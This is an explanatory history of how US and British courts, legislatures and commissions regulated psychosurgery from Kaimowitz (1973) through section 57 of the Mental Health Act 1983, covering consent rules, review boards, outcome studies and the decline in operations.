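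In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court went on to rule that nobody in Doe's position could validly consent to such surgery. They decided the question because the state might revive the programme. They held that valid consent had to be competent, informed and voluntary. Years in an institution where the staff decided almost everything had weakened Doe's ability to make such a decision. He could not be properly informed because the doctors themselves did not know what the operation would do. His choice was also not free, since his release might depend on pleasing them. Doe testified that he had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient.

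The researchers' lawyer argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to consent to almost anything. The judges thought this counted against experimenting on people who could not leave. The lawyer also argued that patients were free to say no, since 13 others had written to refuse the surgery. The court was not persuaded, because nobody had shown how those refusals came about or that anyone had tried to obtain those patients' consent.

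The judges added that the constitution's protection of free speech must also protect a person's ability to form ideas, which the operation could damage. Legal critics found this the weakest part of the decision, arguing that if the constitution protects people's control over their own minds, it is odd to use it to stop a competent person from choosing a treatment. The court limited its ruling to experimental surgery on people held against their will, and accepted that it might decide differently if the operation became established. Because it was a trial court, its ruling did not bind courts elsewhere.

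The case is evidence against relying on internal review, since both committees had approved the experiment. A lawyer and a newspaper stopped the experiment six months before the court ruled.

### Oregon, California and Aden v. Younger

Oregon passed the first comprehensive American law on psychosurgery in 1973. A doctor had to petition a nine-member state board of specialists and lay members appointed by the governor. The board first held a hearing on whether the patient had freely consented, with a lawyer provided for any patient who could not afford one. It then considered whether the operation suited that patient and whether other treatments had failed. A legal guardian could consent for a patient who was unable to.

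California passed two laws on psychosurgery in 1974 and did not let anyone consent on a patient's behalf. For people held under the criminal law, a judge had to approve the operation after hearing from an independent medical expert. For other patients, three physicians had to examine the patient and all agree with the treating doctor. The treating doctor also had to wait at least 72 hours after the patient gave written consent. A doctor who broke these rules could face a $10,000 penalty or lose their licence. The law placed similar controls on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which uses an electric current to cause a seizure.

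Two patients and three doctors challenged the second law, and in *Aden v. Younger* (1976) the Court of Appeals of California struck down its sections on psychosurgery and ECT. The judges objected to four things:

- The doctor had to explain the treatment to a relative, which violated the patient's privacy.
- A treatment had to be "critically needed", which was too vague to apply.
- Patients did not get adequate notice of a hearing on their competence.
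- A committee could overrule a competent patient who had freely chosen ECT.

The court nevertheless upheld the idea of a committee that could refuse psychosurgery even to a competent volunteer. It accepted that a refusal could limit freedom of thought, because untreated mental illness may do so, and that the state therefore needed a very strong reason to interfere. The judges thought the state had one because psychosurgery was experimental and irreversible, a treating doctor might not be objective about it, and money paid after a lawsuit could not repair the damage. They thought ECT was less hazardous and no longer experimental, so the state had no good reason to review a patient's choice once the patient had validly consented.

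California replaced the law the same year with a version that kept the review by three physicians and barred psychosurgery for anyone under 18. The table lists these state rules alongside the two later schemes from the American national commission and the British Parliament.

| Rule | Who can consent | Outside review | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1973 | The patient or a legal guardian | State board of nine | Written report of each outcome |
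| California, 1974 to 1976 | Only the patient | Three physicians, or a judge for people held under criminal law | Reports when a hospital denies a patient's rights, with identities in code |
| US commission's proposal, 1977 | The patient, or a guardian if the patient does not object | Hospital review board, with a national board and a court for vulnerable groups | National record of every operation |
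| England and Wales, 1983 | Only the patient | Independent doctor and two lay people | Doctor's report on the treatment and the patient's condition |

### The National Commission's report

In July 1974 Congress set up the National Commission to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural research. Congress told it to study the use of psychosurgery in the United States from 1968 to 1972, decide whether it was appropriate, and recommend the circumstances, "if any", in which doctors should use it. The 11 commissioners included doctors, lawyers, scientists and ethicists. They extended the study period to 1965 to 1975 to include more patients and longer follow-up.

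Elliot Valenstein, who later wrote a history of lobotomy, reviewed the literature for the Commission. He estimated from the neurosurgeons' survey that Americans had just over 400 operations a year. Four surgeons performed 48% of those reported in 1973. Surgeons who did no more than three a year performed about a quarter of the operations, and Valenstein doubted that they could maintain their skill. On a six-point scale of scientific quality, 41% of American articles on psychosurgery received the lowest rating.

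Because the literature was weak, the Commission paid two teams to examine patients independently. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack of Boston University studied 27 patients of three surgeons and compared them with eight similar people who had not had surgery. Fourteen of the 27 had very favourable results, and another seven improved moderately. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin studied 34 patients of a fourth surgeon and saw 18 of them both before and after the operation. Nine of the 11 who had surgery for persistent pain got complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression got at least partial relief. Results for the other 16 were mixed.

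Neither team found serious mental impairment that it could attribute to the surgery. Mirsky's patients did worse on a test of switching between ways of sorting cards, and Teuber's had trouble learning a maze by touch, although this usually improved with time. Three patients with no history of seizures had them after surgery, and one of them needed permanent medication.

These results surprised people who had expected the Commission to condemn the practice. The Commission also found no evidence that anyone was using psychosurgery for social control or choosing minority patients disproportionately. Among about 600 patients of some of the most active surgeons, one was black and six were Hispanic. These figures countered Breggin's charge about who was having surgery, though they came from the surgeons themselves.

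The medical evidence had larger gaps. The two teams could examine only patients who agreed to take part and whose surgeons cooperated. All the patients were white, and Mirsky had only eight controls. Teuber warned that another surgeon might get different results, and the report suggests that the close bond between these surgeons and their patients may itself have helped the patients.

In *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery* (1977), the health lawyer George Annas objected that the Commission could reach its favourable result only by counting some operations for pain as psychosurgery. The objection has some force, since the pain patients did particularly well and made the overall results look stronger. But even without those 11 patients, and assuming that none of the 16 with mixed results improved, 26 of the remaining 50 got better to some degree.

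The Commission decided against a ban. Since no form of psychosurgery was yet "accepted practice", it wanted a hospital review board to approve every operation after checking the surgeon's competence, the choice of patient, the follow-up plans and the patient's consent. Patients in mental institutions could have only those operations that a new national board had found beneficial for their condition. Operations on children, prisoners, people held against their will and people unable to consent would also need a court's approval. Nobody could operate on an adult who objected, even with a guardian's consent.

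The commissioners also wanted the government to record every operation, support further research and withhold federal money from institutions that broke the rules. Patricia King, a law professor, dissented in part, arguing that a court should review operations on all institutional patients, including those who had entered voluntarily, because the Commission had no data on how voluntary such admissions were. That was a reasonable precaution, given what the Kaimowitz judges had heard about life in an institution.

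### The government's response

Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, replied in November 1978. His *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* praises the Commission's work but declines to create a national system of control. The department had no clear authority over surgery in private practice, where virtually all psychosurgery took place. It chose not to ask Congress for that authority, on the grounds that the operation was rare, often helped and seldom did harm.

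Instead, the department offered to help professional organisations form a joint committee, which would issue guidelines, collect data and encourage hospitals to set up review panels. Compliance would be voluntary, and officials expected professional standards, peer pressure and fear of malpractice suits to be enough. Such pressures had not stopped Freeman in the 1940s, but by 1978 patients had much stronger rights and courts took consent far more seriously.

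The department also promised binding rules for federally supported operations. These were stricter than the Commission's proposals and would have banned surgery on prisoners, children, people confined against their will and anyone unable to consent. But they would have applied to almost nobody, because the Public Health Service was not performing or supporting any psychosurgery and federal health insurance paid for few operations, if any. The department hoped that states would copy the rules, and said it might seek legislation if the voluntary approach failed.

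### Section 57 and the operations that remain

Britain made its controls compulsory. Under section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which applies to England and Wales, a surgeon may not destroy brain tissue to treat a mental disorder unless the patient consents. An independent doctor and two people who are not doctors must certify that the consent is valid, and the doctor must agree that the treatment is appropriate. No relative or court can consent for the patient under this section. The rule protects patients who cannot consent, but it also denies them an operation that might help, which the American commission had thought unfair.

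About 150 people a year had psychosurgery in Britain in the mid-1970s. By the end of the 1980s the number was about 20, and in 1999 it was eight. Surgeons in Australia and New Zealand together performed between 10 and 20 operations a year in the early 1980s, and one or two a year in the 1990s.

Massachusetts General Hospital and a few centres in other countries still perform psychosurgery, mainly on people with severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder whom other treatments have not helped. Surgeons now usually make small cuts or burns in precisely chosen places. Increasingly, they instead implant electrodes, which stimulate the brain without deliberately destroying any of it. In the Australian state of Victoria, all 12 applications to the review board between 2007 and 2012 were for electrodes.

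National bans have not always lasted. Decades after the Soviet ban, an institute in St Petersburg began treating drug addiction by destroying brain tissue, and operated on about 85 people a year from 1998. China banned surgery for addiction in 2004 and later narrowed the other permitted uses, but by 2017 doctors in Shanghai were again operating on people with schizophrenia.

### Whether law ended lobotomy or restricted its publication

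Outside the Soviet Union, law did not end lobotomy. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a law review article on the Michigan case, notes that nobody legally challenged psychosurgery in the United States until 1973, when lobotomy was no longer common. British doctors had already cut psychosurgery from about 500 operations a year to 150 before Parliament passed section 57.

Law may have done more to limit the operations that replaced lobotomy. The number of operations in Britain fell by about another 85% between the mid-1970s and the end of the 1980s, and section 57 took effect during that period. Better drugs and the operation's bad reputation could also explain much of the fall. The law most clearly affected who could have surgery. After Kaimowitz, a Michigan researcher could hardly propose the same experiment on another confined patient, and California banned the surgery for children.

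None of these courts, legislatures or commissions restricted publication of the method. Freeman was still recommending the transorbital operation in a leading psychiatric journal in the 1950s. Valenstein found about 700 English-language articles on psychosurgery and related questions published since 1970. The Commission complained that doctors published too little. At most 27% of the American neurosurgeons who performed psychosurgery reported their results, so other doctors could not learn from most of the failures.

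Regulators controlled the operation itself by deciding which patients could consent to it, who had to approve it and what the surgeon had to report afterwards. They could enforce these rules through a doctor's licence or a hospital's funding. A doctor in Oregon could read any account of the technique, but after 1973 needed the state board's permission to use it on a patient.
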